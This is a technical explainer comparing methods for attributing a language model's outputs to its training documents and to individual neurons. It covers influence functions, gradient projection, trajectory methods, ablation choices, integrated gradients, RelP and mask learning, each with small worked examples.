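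The eigenvalue correction corrects part of this error. EK-FAC finds the eigenvectors of A and B, then measures the average squared gradient along the direction defined by each pair, instead of multiplying the two eigenvalues. For the one-weight layer, this recovers 4 and 8.5 exactly. In larger layers, it corrects the curvature along the chosen directions but not the directions themselves. EK-FAC then adds the damping term λ to each measured value, so the score approximates the damped influence function, which in turn approximates the PBRF.

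Fitting A and B takes one pass over the data, or over a sample of it, and the correction takes another. Sindlinger and colleagues found that the correction made little difference, since scores with and without it had a rank correlation of at least 0.97. For the Llama layer above, EK-FAC stores nearly five numbers per weight. Its factorisation also limits it to certain kinds of layer, which Kreer and colleagues list as linear and convolutional.

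Scoring still requires a full-size gradient for every document. To avoid recomputing these gradients for each query, implementations compress the query gradients, hold many of them in memory and score them all in one pass over the documents. A new batch of queries needs another pass.

### Projecting gradients: TRAK, LoGra and TrackStar

Random projection avoids repeated passes. We multiply each gradient by a random matrix P that shortens it from p numbers to k, and save the result. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, dot products between the short vectors approximate those between the long ones, and the error shrinks as k grows. Scoring a new query then requires only its own gradient and one short dot product per document.

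The lemma covers dot products between gradients, but the influence function also contains H⁻¹. Deng and colleagues' survey notes that multiplying by H can move a vector partly out of the subspace that P keeps, and the projected calculation loses that part.

TRAK, from 2023, takes gradients of the correct token's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of its loss. Let φ(z) be the projected gradient for z, let Φ be the matrix that stacks these vectors for all documents, and let p̄(z) be the average probability that the model gives to the tokens of z. The score is

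s(z) = (1 − p̄(z)) φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(z)

TRAK derives this formula by treating the log-odds as a linear function of the parameters near their trained values, which eliminates all second derivatives of the model. It also drops two scaling terms that had little effect in the original experiments. The matrix ΦᵀΦ has only k² entries, or 16 million for k = 4,000, so a computer can invert it directly. The factor 1 − p̄(z) reduces the scores of documents that the model already predicts well.

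TRAK averages its results over several models to reduce noise from training. Each model needs its own gradient pass, projection and stored vectors. The largest language-model experiment the survey lists for TRAK used ten models with 300 million parameters each.

For larger models, the projection matrix becomes a problem in itself. Shortening the gradient of the 59-million-weight layer to 256 numbers would take a matrix of 15 billion random entries. LoGra, from 2024, exploits the fact that the gradient at each token has the form b aᵀ. It projects a and b separately and multiplies the results. With 16 numbers on each side, the output again has 256 numbers, but the two projection matrices have fewer than 300,000 entries between them. LoGra then applies the damped influence formula inside each layer's small space and adds the layers together:

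s(z) = sum over layers of g̃(q)ᵀ (F̃ + λI)⁻¹ g̃(z)

where g̃ is a projected gradient and F̃ is the average of g̃ g̃ᵀ for that layer. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices while the original weights stay fixed. LoGra's projection reduced each document's gradient from 129.9 million numbers to 126,976.

TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, uses the same two-sided projection and adds three corrections:

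u(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z) / √V)

s(z) = u(q) · u(z) / (‖u(q)‖ ‖u(z)‖)

V holds a running average of the squared gradient for each parameter, which the optimiser already keeps during training. Dividing by the square root of V stops a few parameters with huge gradients from dominating the score. R is used in place of the Hessian and is built from products of projected gradients. Because u(q) and u(z) each contain R^(−1/2), their dot product contains R⁻¹. The denominator turns the dot product into a cosine.

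With R estimated from training documents alone, the top results often imitated the template of the question. Chang and colleagues therefore mixed in a second matrix estimated from the queries:

R = λ R(queries) + (1 − λ) R(training)

They set λ to 0.99 for the web corpus, which reduced the weight of the roughly 1,000 gradient components, out of 65,536, that the queries had most in common. This also makes a document's score for one query depend on the other queries in the set. For example, adding fifty questions about capitals can change the score of a page about Warsaw, even though the model and the page stay the same.

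The saved gradients for 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the results were still improving at this projection size, but Chang and colleagues didn't have enough memory to use a larger one.

### Following the training run

The methods above, apart from TracIn, work from the finished model. Another family reconstructs how a change at one training step carries through to the end. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, describe its target as the effect of leaving z out of a single step t*, while every other batch stays the same. Up to a constant for the batch size, the estimate is

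s(z) = η g_T(q)ᵀ [product over later steps t of (I − ηₜHₜ)] g_t*(z)

Here g_T(q) is the query's gradient at the end of training, g_t*(z) is the document's gradient when the model trained on it, and Hₜ is the Hessian on the batch at step t. The factors in the middle describe how later training changes a small shift in the parameters. In a direction with curvature 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step keeps 80 percent of the shift, so 11 percent is left after ten steps. In a flat direction, the whole shift remains. TracIn leaves out these factors, so in effect it treats every direction as flat.

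Calculating the product separately for each document would be very slow. A more efficient version works backwards from the last training step, updating one summary matrix, so a single sweep covers the whole run. The matrix has p² entries, so large models again need projection or a split into layers. The sweep also requires the original run's checkpoints, batches and learning rates, which few developers release.

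SOURCE, from 2024, approximates the same process by dividing training into segments and holding the learning rate and the Hessian constant within each one. Suppose a segment lasts Δ steps. In a direction with curvature μ, the surviving effects of a document used at every step add up to

F(μ) = [1 − (1 − ημ)^Δ] / μ

and to ηΔ if the curvature is zero. The table compares the weight that three methods give to a direction when η = 0.1 and Δ = 10.

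| Curvature μ | TracIn | SOURCE | Influence function, no damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.96 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

SOURCE behaves like TracIn in directions where the loss is flat and training hasn't had time to converge, and like the influence function in curved directions, where training has converged. It needs a Hessian approximation and a gradient pass at every checkpoint. Yu and colleagues tested a further simplified version with eight checkpoints, which ignores how later training segments change the effects of earlier ones.

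MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, avoids these approximations. It differentiates backwards through every training step to compute the exact derivative, for that run, of the query's target quantity with respect to each document's weight. However, a derivative describes the effect of small changes in weight, and removing a whole document is a larger change. The backward calculation must also be repeated for each new query. Sindlinger and colleagues left both MAGIC and SOURCE out of their experiments because these methods scale poorly to many queries.

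### The Bayesian influence function

Kreer and colleagues replace the inverse Hessian with random sampling. They move the parameters around near their trained values, record the loss on every document and every query at each position, and look for losses that rise and fall together:

s(z) = covariance of L(z, θ) and L(q, θ)

They draw the parameters θ from a distribution whose density is proportional to

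exp(−total training loss at θ − (γ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖²)

where θ̂ is the trained model and γ controls how closely the samples stay around it. Each sampling step follows the gradient on a small batch, pulls the parameters back towards θ̂ and adds random noise.

Using the covariance avoids computing the inverse Hessian directly. Near a minimum, this distribution is roughly a bell curve whose spread is the inverse of the damped Hessian of the total loss. If each loss is also close to linear over that range, the covariance approximately equals g(q)ᵀ times this inverse times g(z), which is the damped influence function. The sampled covariance also includes the effects of curvature in the individual losses. In the example with the training numbers 1, 2 and 6, the exact covariance for removing 6 (with γ = 0) is −0.94, compared with −1 from the influence formula and −0.375 from retraining.

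The method has no fitting stage, works with any differentiable layer and stores only the recorded losses. Its computation goes into running the model on all the documents and queries at every draw. Kreer and colleagues used 2,000 draws to score 400 text sequences against 18 queries. On the largest models in that comparison, the method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, which needs a lot of computation for fitting even when we want only a few scores. But EK-FAC was about five times faster on an image network with 2 million parameters.

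Scoring a whole pretraining corpus would reverse the first result, because two thousand forward runs over every document take as much compute as several hundred gradient passes, while EK-FAC needs about three. In their conference slides, Kreer and colleagues say the method currently scales to 50 million tokens and models of about 3 billion parameters. They also list the choice of sampling settings as an open problem. Some of these settings, including γ, help define the distribution, so changing them changes the quantity being estimated as well as the accuracy of the estimate.

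### Similarity without gradients

Three methods that need much less computation rank documents by how similar they are to the query. The first, often called RepSim, compares the model's hidden states, the vectors in its residual stream. Yu and colleagues take the final-layer hidden state at the last token of the query and of each document, then rank the documents by cosine similarity to the query. This requires one forward pass over the documents and storage for a few thousand numbers per document.

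Text embeddings come from a separate model trained to give similar vectors to texts with related meanings. Chang and colleagues used Gecko, a Google model that represents a text with 768 numbers. At four bytes per number, vectors for their whole corpus would fill about 1.1 terabytes, compared with 87 terabytes for TrackStar.

BM25 uses no neural network. It adds up a score for each query word t that occurs in the document:

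BM25(q, z) = sum over t of IDF(t) × c(k₁ + 1) / [c + k₁(1 − b + b × length of z / average length)]

c is the number of times t occurs in z. The constant k₁, which Yu and colleagues set to 1.5, limits how much repetition raises the score, and b, which they set to 0.75, penalises long documents. IDF gives rare words more weight. In a collection of a million documents, a word found in 100 of them has an IDF of 9.2, and a word found in 50,000 has an IDF of 3.0, so "Warsaw" would count for much more than "capital".

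BM25 and text embeddings produce the same ranking whichever language model we want to explain, even one that never trained on the documents. Hidden states depend on the model, but they show how it represents a document now, whether or not the document was in its training data. None of the three estimates a counterfactual, so they serve mainly as baselines. Researchers also use word matching or embeddings to pick a few thousand candidates for a compute-intensive estimator. This step excludes any influential document that shares no words or topic with the query.

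### Choices that change a ranking

Two researchers can use the same estimator and still get different rankings, and a difference in sign is the easiest cause to miss. Kreer and colleagues, like Koh and Liang, measure the effect of adding weight to a document, so they put a minus sign in front of the covariance and helpful documents get negative scores. TRAK's log-odds rise as the model improves, so its developers reversed the sign of the removal effect to keep helpful documents positive. Sorting from high to low under the wrong convention puts the most harmful documents first. Sorting by absolute value avoids this mistake but, as with neurons, mixes helpful and harmful entries.

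Dividing influence scores by the length of each document's gradient can reverse the ranking of two documents. For example, suppose the query gradient is (1, 0) and the two documents are a short sentence and a long web page.

| Document | Gradient | Gradient length | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentence | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Long web page | (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |

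The sentence has the higher cosine because its gradient is closer in direction to the query's, but the web page has the higher dot product because its gradient is five times as long. A training step on the page would lower the query loss more, but it would also change much else in the model. Normalising the query's gradient doesn't change the ranking, since it divides every document's score by the same number.

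Contrary to this reasoning, Chang and colleagues found that cosine similarity was better than the dot product at finding documents with a large effect on the query. In their test of one extra training step, the top ten web passages chosen by cosine raised the probability of the correct answer by 1.95 percentage points on average, compared with 0.04 for those chosen by dot product. Without normalisation, the top results were often long, irrelevant passages. They conclude that normalising removes noise from the estimates. However, a normalised score no longer estimates how much the loss would change if we removed the document.

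Document length also affects influence scores through the loss. Chang and colleagues sum the gradients of a document's tokens, while Yu and colleagues average them. Compared with summing, averaging divides the score of a 1,000-token page by 1,000 and that of a 10-token sentence by 10. Both methods give identical results under cosine similarity.

Most of these scores are sums over layers, so leaving out a layer removes its term. Chang and colleagues include every parameter except the token embeddings. Other researchers keep only the MLP layers, only the last layer or only the LoRA matrices. Deng and colleagues warn in their survey that a single layer may not capture a document's overall influence.

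Most language models are trained with Adam or a variant such as AdamW, rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's update by the square root of its average squared gradient. Suppose a model has two parameters, for which these square roots are 4 and 1. If the query gradient is (1, 1) and two documents have gradients (4, 0) and (0, 2), their dot products with the query are 4 and 2. After Adam's division, the documents' updates are (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the scores become 1 and 2 and the second document now ranks first. TrackStar's correction is stronger than Adam's because it divides the query gradient as well as the document's.

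Besides this division, Adam carries averages of past gradients forward, so removing a document changes the direction and size of later updates. Deng and colleagues (2026) trace how a small change in one document's gradient affects the parameters and both of Adam's running averages. For GPT-2 at one learning rate, this raised the scores' rank correlation from 0.37 to 0.73 when compared with the measured effects of leaving documents out of single training steps.

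Papers can also use different formulas under the same method name. For example, Sindlinger and colleagues tested a version of TrackStar without the optimiser correction, while Yu and colleagues left out both that correction and the matrix estimated from queries.

Scores from K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, also depend on the implementation. Sindlinger and colleagues applied the curvature correction in three ways, using 16 query pairs for each of four grammatical phenomena. Two of the methods, projecting the gradients after the curvature correction and merging the projection and correction into one step, gave similar scores, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. The third method, which compressed the query gradients but left the documents' gradients at full size, had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the other two.

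### Methods, targets and costs

In this table, C is the number of checkpoints, M the number of models, N the number of parameter draws and k the length of a projected gradient.

| Method | What the score approximates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | Drop in query loss from one more step on the document | 1 gradient pass |
| Gradient cosine | The same drop per unit of gradient length | 1 gradient pass |
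| TracIn | Sum of the immediate drops during training | C gradient passes, C saved models |
| EK-FAC | Damped influence function, and so the PBRF | 2 fitting passes, then 1 gradient pass per batch of queries |
| TRAK | Influence function for a linearised model, averaged over M models | M gradient passes, M × k numbers per document |
| LoGra | Damped influence function in a projected space | 1 gradient pass, k numbers per document |
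| TrackStar | Projected influence per unit of corrected gradient length | 1 gradient pass, k numbers per document |
| SOURCE | Effect of removal, followed through training in segments | C Hessian fits, C gradient passes |
| MAGIC | Exact derivative for one training run | A backward trip through all of training for each query |
| Bayesian influence function | Change in average query loss over nearby parameters | N forward runs over documents and queries, plus sampling |
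| Hidden-state similarity | No counterfactual; similarity inside the model | 1 forward run, one vector per document |
| Text embeddings | No counterfactual; similarity of meaning | 1 forward run of a separate model |
| BM25 | No counterfactual; shared words | A word index |

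## What does a neuron's attribution score measure, and how is it computed?

The reference for a neuron's score is the effect of ablating the neuron, which is the change in the target quantity when a researcher replaces the neuron's activation h with another value h*. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) average this change over many pairs of prompts, taking h* from the second prompt of each pair. If the target is a logit difference, ablating a helpful neuron lowers it, so the change is negative. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues keep that sign, while Arora and colleagues reverse it so that helpful neurons get positive scores. The scoring formulas below use the reversed sign.

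### Zero, average or another prompt

The choice of h* can change the result severalfold. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on our query, 4.5 on average over a dataset and 1 on a second prompt, and the target rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation.

| Replacement | New activation | Change in target |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −1.0 |
| Average | 4.5 | −0.1 |
| Value on the second prompt | 1 | −0.8 |

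Zero ablation needs no other data and counts everything the neuron adds. But this neuron's activation is usually far from zero, so setting it to zero may give later layers an input unlike any in training, and that unusual input may cause part of the measured damage. Arora and colleagues mention this drawback and use mean ablation in their main tests.

Mean ablation keeps the neuron's average contribution, so it measures only the effect of the neuron's difference from that average on the query. Mean-ablating a neuron that adds the same large amount on every prompt has no effect, even if the model would fail without that neuron. The result also depends on which dataset the average is taken over. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", which need the verbs "is"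 and "are". It averages over equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, so replacing activations with the average removes information about number but keeps what the sentences have in common. Using an average over ordinary web text would remove much more information.

An average can also be a value that the neuron never takes. If its activation is 0 for singular subjects and 6 for plural ones, the mean is 3. Replacing the activation with its value from another prompt avoids this, although the new value may still be inconsistent with the other activations. This method requires a matched second prompt, and it gives a score of zero to a neuron that is equally active on both. In the agreement task, a neuron that signals "a verb comes next" could be essential and still score zero.

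Yao and colleagues use two kinds of ablation to answer different questions. Let G be the average log-ratio of the probabilities of the right and wrong verbs for the original sentences. On the counterfactual sentences the same ratio is normally negative. They define

necessity = (G original − G with mean ablation) / G original

sufficiency = (G original − G with replacement) / (G original − G counterfactual)

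Suppose G is 3 on the original sentences and −3 on the counterfactual ones. If mean ablation of some neurons lowers G to 0.6, their necessity is 0.8. If replacement lowers it to −1.5, their sufficiency is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Mean ablation typically brings the probabilities of the two verbs closer together, whereas replacement can make the wrong verb more likely than the right one. Sufficiency here means that swapping these neurons' activations is enough to switch the verb. The usual test of sufficiency instead keeps the top-ranked units and ablates the rest.

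### Two neurons and 2ⁿ combinations

A neuron's effect depends on which other neurons are active. Suppose a model outputs min(1, a + b), where a and b are the activations of two neurons. Both activations are 1, and the replacement value is zero.

| Active neurons | Output |
|---|---|
| a and b | 1 |
| a only | 1 |
| b only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Ablating either neuron alone doesn't change the output, but ablating both lowers it by 1. Much the same is true of the six neurons responsible for "an" in Llama 3.1 8B and of duplicate documents in training data.

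A full account of the neurons' effects would list the model's output for every combination of active and ablated neurons. For n neurons there are 2ⁿ combinations, so testing them all takes 2ⁿ runs of the model (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026, *Matryoshka Attribution*). The 23 neurons that Arora and colleagues picked out for the Dallas question have 8.4 million combinations. For all 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the number of combinations has about 138,000 digits.

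Even ablating neurons one at a time takes a lot of computation. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two units, because its activation differs between them. A ten-token prompt has about 4.6 million units, and ablating each one takes a separate run of the model.

### Activation times gradient

Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, can also return the gradient of the target with respect to every activation at once. Multiplying each gradient by the change in activation gives

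score = (h − h*) × ∂f/∂h

Researchers also call this attribution patching or input times gradient. It takes one forward and one backward pass for all neurons together, plus another forward pass if h* comes from a second prompt. If the replacement value is zero, the score is the activation times the gradient.

The formula is exact if the target changes linearly as the neuron moves from h to h*. Otherwise, the slope at h can give a wrong estimate. In the two-neuron example, a + b is 2, well past the point where the output stops rising, so the gradient is zero for both neurons and both score 0. These scores correctly predict the effect of removing one neuron, but not the effect of removing both.

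It can also be wrong about a single neuron. If b were 0 and a were 2, the output would still be 1 and the gradient would still be zero, but ablating neuron a would lower the output to 0.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of path

Integrated gradients deal with bends by averaging the gradient over many points between h* and h. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used this to score the neurons of BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks. Their target is P, the probability of the correct word in prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They scale a neuron up from 0 to its real activation in m = 20 steps:

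score = h × (1/m) × sum over k = 1 to m of ∂P/∂h, taken at activation (k/m)h

Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein apply the same formula to models that predict the next token.

This formula varies only one neuron's activation. The integral of a derivative equals the difference between the function's values at the endpoints, so with enough steps the score equals P at the real activation minus P at zero. This is the effect of zero ablation with the sign reversed, and one extra forward run would give the same number without gradients. In the two-neuron example, moving a from 0 to 1 while b stays at 1 keeps a + b at 1 or above, so the gradient is zero at all 20 points and a scores 0. By symmetry, b also scores 0.

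The running time reported by Dai and colleagues suggests that their code scales many neurons together. They needed 13.3 seconds on average to find the neurons for one fact with nine prompts. BERT-base has 36,864 neurons, so a separate 20-step path for each would take about 6.6 million gradient calculations, or 500,000 a second, which is implausible for the V100 processors they used. Scaling all the neurons in a layer together would take only 2,160 calculations. Similarly, Arora and colleagues give a formula for integrated gradients that moves one neuron, but they report 10 backward passes, far too few to give every neuron a separate path.

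The difference matters because a joint path measures something else. Suppose all the neurons move together from h* to h, and t is the fraction of the way they have gone:

score of neuron i = (hᵢ − hᵢ*) × average over t from 0 to 1 of ∂f/∂hᵢ at h* + t(h − h*)

In the example, both activations equal t. The output is 2t until t reaches 0.5 and stays at 1 afterwards, so each neuron has a gradient of 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, which gives it a score of 0.5. If the code varies the activations one layer at a time, the neurons still score 0.5 each if they share a layer, but 0 each if they are in different layers.

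The two scores of 0.5 add up to 1, the full difference between the output with both neurons active and the output with neither. This is the sum property:

sum of scores = f(q) − f(baseline)

The baseline is the state in which every unit has its replacement value. Removing either neuron alone has no effect, but neither score is zero because the joint path divides the effect of removing both neurons between them.

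The Shapley value would also give each neuron 0.5 here, but the two methods can disagree. If a = 1 and b = 3, the joint path reaches an output of 1 at t = 0.25, so a scores 0.25 and b scores 0.75. The Shapley value is still 0.5 for each, because either neuron alone is enough to produce an output of 1.

In a deep network, the activations of neurons in early layers determine those in later layers, so we can't simply move all the activations along straight lines. Arora and colleagues describe two methods that instead move the model's input from the counterfactual prompt to the original one and let the activations change in response. Conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the neuron's change in activation during that step, then adds up the results. The other method, which they call IG-inputs, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the neuron's total change in activation.

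The two formulas give the same result if the activation changes steadily. Suppose instead that both neurons in our example stay at 0 for the first half of the path and rise to 1 during the second half. The output then stops rising three-quarters of the way along. Conductance still gives each neuron 0.5, but IG-inputs gives each 0.75, and the total of 1.5 breaks the sum property. Arora, Acharya and colleagues call IG-inputs mathematically incorrect, though they found that the two strongly agree on a standard benchmark.

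### The log-probability increase

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoid both gradients and repeated runs. A neuron with activation h and output vector v adds hv to the residual stream. Let x be the stream just before the MLP adds its output, including the attention output of the same block. For the correct token w, the score is

score = ln p(w | x + hv) − ln p(w | x)

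Here p(w | x) is the probability of w if we convert x directly into logits, as though no layers followed.

Their small example shows why the score includes x as well as the neuron. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, x gives them logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the first token is correct. Its probability is 0.03. A neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 raises this to 0.20, a log-probability increase of 1.8. A neuron that adds 6, 4, 4 and 4 has the same effect, although it adds twice as much to the correct logit, because adding an extra 3 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Doubling the first neuron's activation makes it add 6, 2, 2 and 2, which raises the probability to 0.64, a log-probability increase of 3.0.

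Yu and Ananiadou chose the logarithm partly because they want the combined score of two vectors to be close to the sum of their separate scores. For whole attention and MLP outputs, taken in order, the increases add up exactly, since each one starts where the previous one ended. The increases for neurons in the same MLP may not add up exactly, because the formula adds each neuron to x without the others. The logarithm also gives more credit to earlier layers. In Llama-7B, the neurons that most increased the plain probability were all in layers 23 to 31, while those chosen by log-probability came from layers 17 to 31. The correct token may still have a tiny probability in the middle layers, so even a large relative increase there adds little to the plain probability.

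We can apply this method to the two-neuron example by replacing the log-probability with min(1, ·). If the neurons are in the same layer, the method adds each one to a stream that contains neither, so both score 1. If a is in an earlier layer, a scores 1 and b scores 0, because the stream already contains a when the method adds b. The scores therefore depend on the order of the layers, even when the neurons are interchangeable.

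The method also misses everything a neuron does through later layers. A neuron that detects "Poland" might have no direct effect on the logit of "Warsaw" but activate another neuron that raises it. Yu and Ananiadou call a neuron that directly raises the answer's logit a value neuron, and one that helps activate it a query neuron. To find query neurons, they take the dot product of the vector each earlier neuron adds to the residual stream and the value neuron's input weights, then rank the neurons by the result. This score also measures only the direct connection between two neurons.

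### RelP

RelP, short for relevance patching, keeps the simple formula of activation times gradient but changes how the gradient passes backwards through the model:

score = (h − h*) × ∂f/∂h in a replacement model

The replacement model gives the same output on the query, but it treats certain quantities as constants during the backward pass, so each nonlinear step becomes a multiplication by a fixed number. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took these rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that traces an output back through a network and is designed to keep the total credit the same at every layer.

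| Part of the model | What it computes | What RelP does |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divides the stream by a measure of its size | Freezes the divisor |
| SiLU, a nonlinear function | x × σ(x) | Freezes σ(x) |
| Attention | A weighted sum of vectors from other positions | Freezes the weights |
| Gated MLP | The product of two projections of the same input | Halves the gradient |

σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88 and SiLU gives 1.76. The true slope at that point is 1.09, so input times gradient gives 2.18, more than the whole output. With σ(x) frozen, the slope is 0.88 and input times gradient gives exactly 1.76.

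The half rule prevents credit from doubling each time it passes through an MLP. Models such as Llama compute the MLP's hidden layer by multiplying two projections of the same input, after passing one of them through SiLU. If the two factors are 2 and 3, their product is 6. The gradient with respect to each factor is the other factor, so factor times gradient is 6 for both, which adds up to 12. Halving the gradients gives 3 for each, which adds up to the correct total of 6. Arora and colleagues prove the general case. With σ frozen, doubling the MLP's input multiplies its output by four, and for any such function, input times gradient sums to twice the output by Euler's theorem.

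Arora and colleagues conclude that RelP has the sum property with a zero baseline and needs only one backward pass. The property holds for everything that passes through a given layer, of which MLP neurons are only a part. We can't add up the scores of neurons in different layers, because early neurons act partly through later ones and the total would count the same credit twice.

Because RelP freezes the attention weights, a neuron's score omits any effect the neuron has on the answer by changing which earlier token the model attends to. Arora, Acharya and colleagues tested several variants that propagate some attribution through the attention weights. One of these, RelP+QK, removes the freezing rule for attention, which breaks the sum property.

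RelP's scores can also depend on how we write the same function. The output of our example is min(1, x) with x = a + b = 2. If we write it as x times a multiplier, in the way RelP treats SiLU, the multiplier is 0.5. Freezing it gives each neuron a gradient of 0.5 and a score of 0.5. But we could also write min(1, x) as 1 − max(0, 1 − x). At x = 2 the second term is 0 and so is its frozen multiplier, so both neurons score 0 and all the credit goes to the constant 1. Integrated gradients give the same scores for both versions, because they use only the function's actual slopes.

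### Learning a mask

Another way to rank neurons is to search directly for small sets that preserve the behaviour. Mask learning gives each neuron a mask α between 0 and 1 and runs the model with

new activation = α × (the neuron's own activation) + (1 − α) × (its activation on the counterfactual prompt)

At α = 1 the neuron works normally, and at α = 0 its activation is fully replaced with the counterfactual one. Gradient descent then adjusts the masks to replace as much as possible while keeping the original answer.

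Older versions add a penalty for each neuron they keep. One, differentiable binary masking, sets α = σ(s/τ), where s is a learned score and the temperature τ falls during training, which pushes the masks towards 0 or 1. Another adds random noise to the masks and penalises the expected number of neurons left active. In both, the strength of the penalty determines the size of the set, so finding good sets of many sizes requires training many times. When Arora, Acharya and colleagues did this for both methods, it took about 50 times as much computation as their own method.

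Their method, Matryoshka Attribution, replaces the penalty with a budget that changes at every step. All scores start at zero, and each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a budget k at random between 1 and n − 1, where n is the number of neurons.
2. Draw a pair of prompts from the dataset, with their two answers.
3. Set each mask to α = σ(s + c), choosing the number c so that the masks add up to k.
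4. Run the model on the original prompt with these masks.
5. Compute a loss that is low when the model still prefers the original answer.
6. Backpropagate the loss to the scores and update them.

For example, suppose three neurons have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1, c is about −1.11 and the masks are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, c is about 1.11 and the masks are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every mask grows as the budget grows, so each smaller set is contained in the larger ones. One list of scores can therefore be used for sets of every size.

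The gradient shows what the scores learn. Under plain gradient descent, a neuron's score changes at each step in proportion to

α(1 − α) × (the neuron's benefit − the weighted average benefit)

The benefit is again activation times gradient, but it is computed while the other neurons are partly replaced. A neuron's score rises when restoring that neuron would lower the loss more than restoring an average neuron would. The factor α(1 − α) is largest at α = 0.5, so learning mostly changes the scores of neurons near the boundary between kept and replaced.

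Suppose the two-neuron example has a third neuron, d, that has no effect on the output. Ablating any one of the three changes nothing, so single ablations can't distinguish d from the others. Suppose also that the first training step uses a budget of 1, zero as the replacement value and the negative of the output as the loss. All masks are 1/3, so a + b is 2/3, and the output still rises as a + b increases. The benefits are 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 2/3. With a learning rate of 1, the scores of a and b rise to 0.07 and the score of d falls to −0.15. With a budget of 2, a + b would be 4/3, where the output is flat, so no score would change. The method therefore needs the small budgets to detect that a and b matter, and it leaves their scores tied.

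Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that a neuron's first update is, on average, approximately a constant multiple of the difference between its integrated gradient along a joint path and the average integrated gradient over all neurons. The constant is negative because training lowers the loss, and the error is small when there are many neurons. The integral weights each point on the path by 6t(1 − t), where t is the fraction kept, so the middle of the path counts most. Drawing small budgets more often shifts this weight towards small sets. After the first update, the neurons have different masks, so the method no longer follows the straight path.

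Several choices can still affect the ranking. With the Adam optimiser at its usual settings, the first update depends almost entirely on the sign of each gradient, not its size. For individual neurons, Arora, Acharya and colleagues therefore raised a small constant in Adam's formula from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², so that the gradient's size also affects the update. Training also uses partly replaced activations, but the final evaluation replaces a neuron completely or not at all. The method produces one ranking for a whole dataset, usually after 5,000 training steps for neurons, whereas the other formulas can score a single query.

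### Costs and results in the two-neuron example

In this table, n is the number of neurons, m the number of steps on a path and T the number of training steps. The replacement value is zero.

| Method | Main cost | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating one neuron at a time | n + 1 forward passes | 0 | 0 |
| Activation times gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, one neuron at a time | m backward passes per neuron | 0 | 0 |
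| Integrated gradients, joint path | m backward passes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Log-probability increase, same layer | 1 forward pass, then a conversion to logits for each neuron | 1 | 1 |
| Log-probability increase, a in an earlier layer | The same | 1 | 0 |
| RelP | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 0.5 or 0 | 0.5 or 0 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | T forward and backward passes per dataset | Tied with b | Tied with a |

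The zeros correctly give the effect of removing one neuron, and the pairs that add up to 1 correctly give the effect of removing both. No single score per neuron could give both effects, because the effect of removing both neurons is not the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Yao and colleagues therefore use RelP only to propose candidate neurons, then ablate the candidates to check them.

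### What the sum property can't guarantee

A method with the sum property accounts for the whole output, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that this guarantees little. Its theorem covers methods that have both the sum property and linearity. Linearity means that if a function is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Standard integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, have both properties. The theorem concerns scores for a model's inputs, but we can apply it to neurons by treating the activations in one layer as the inputs to the rest of the network.

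For a function f of a single feature x, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1, the sum property forces the score to be f(1) − f(0). A function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 therefore has a score of 1, and so does one that starts at 0, rises to 1.2 at x = 0.9 and then falls to 1 at x = 1. We can't use the score to distinguish these functions, even though a small increase in x from its current value raises the output of the first and may lower the output of the second. Linearity extends the problem to functions of many features, because each of the other features can add its own separate function to the output without changing the score of x.

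Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a test. Someone sees only the scores and has to decide between two kinds of behaviour near the current input, such as rising and falling. A person who ignores the scores and answers "falling" with probability p is right with probability p if the function falls and 1 − p if it rises. These two probabilities add up to 1, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on the scores can guarantee a higher total. The proof requires the baseline to lie at least partly outside the region being tested. It also requires the class of possible models to be rich enough to contain functions like the two above, and ordinary neural networks meet this condition.

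This is a worst-case result about all the functions a network could represent, and a trained language model is only one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both for simple polynomial models and on eight standard datasets of tables and images. But when each feature affects the output separately, a score with both properties still gives exactly the change from setting that feature to its baseline. It doesn't give the effect of a smaller change, such as doubling or halving a neuron's activation, and when neurons interact it can also be wrong about full ablation.

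The theorem doesn't cover simple gradients, which we can use to answer questions about very small changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model with the relevant changes.

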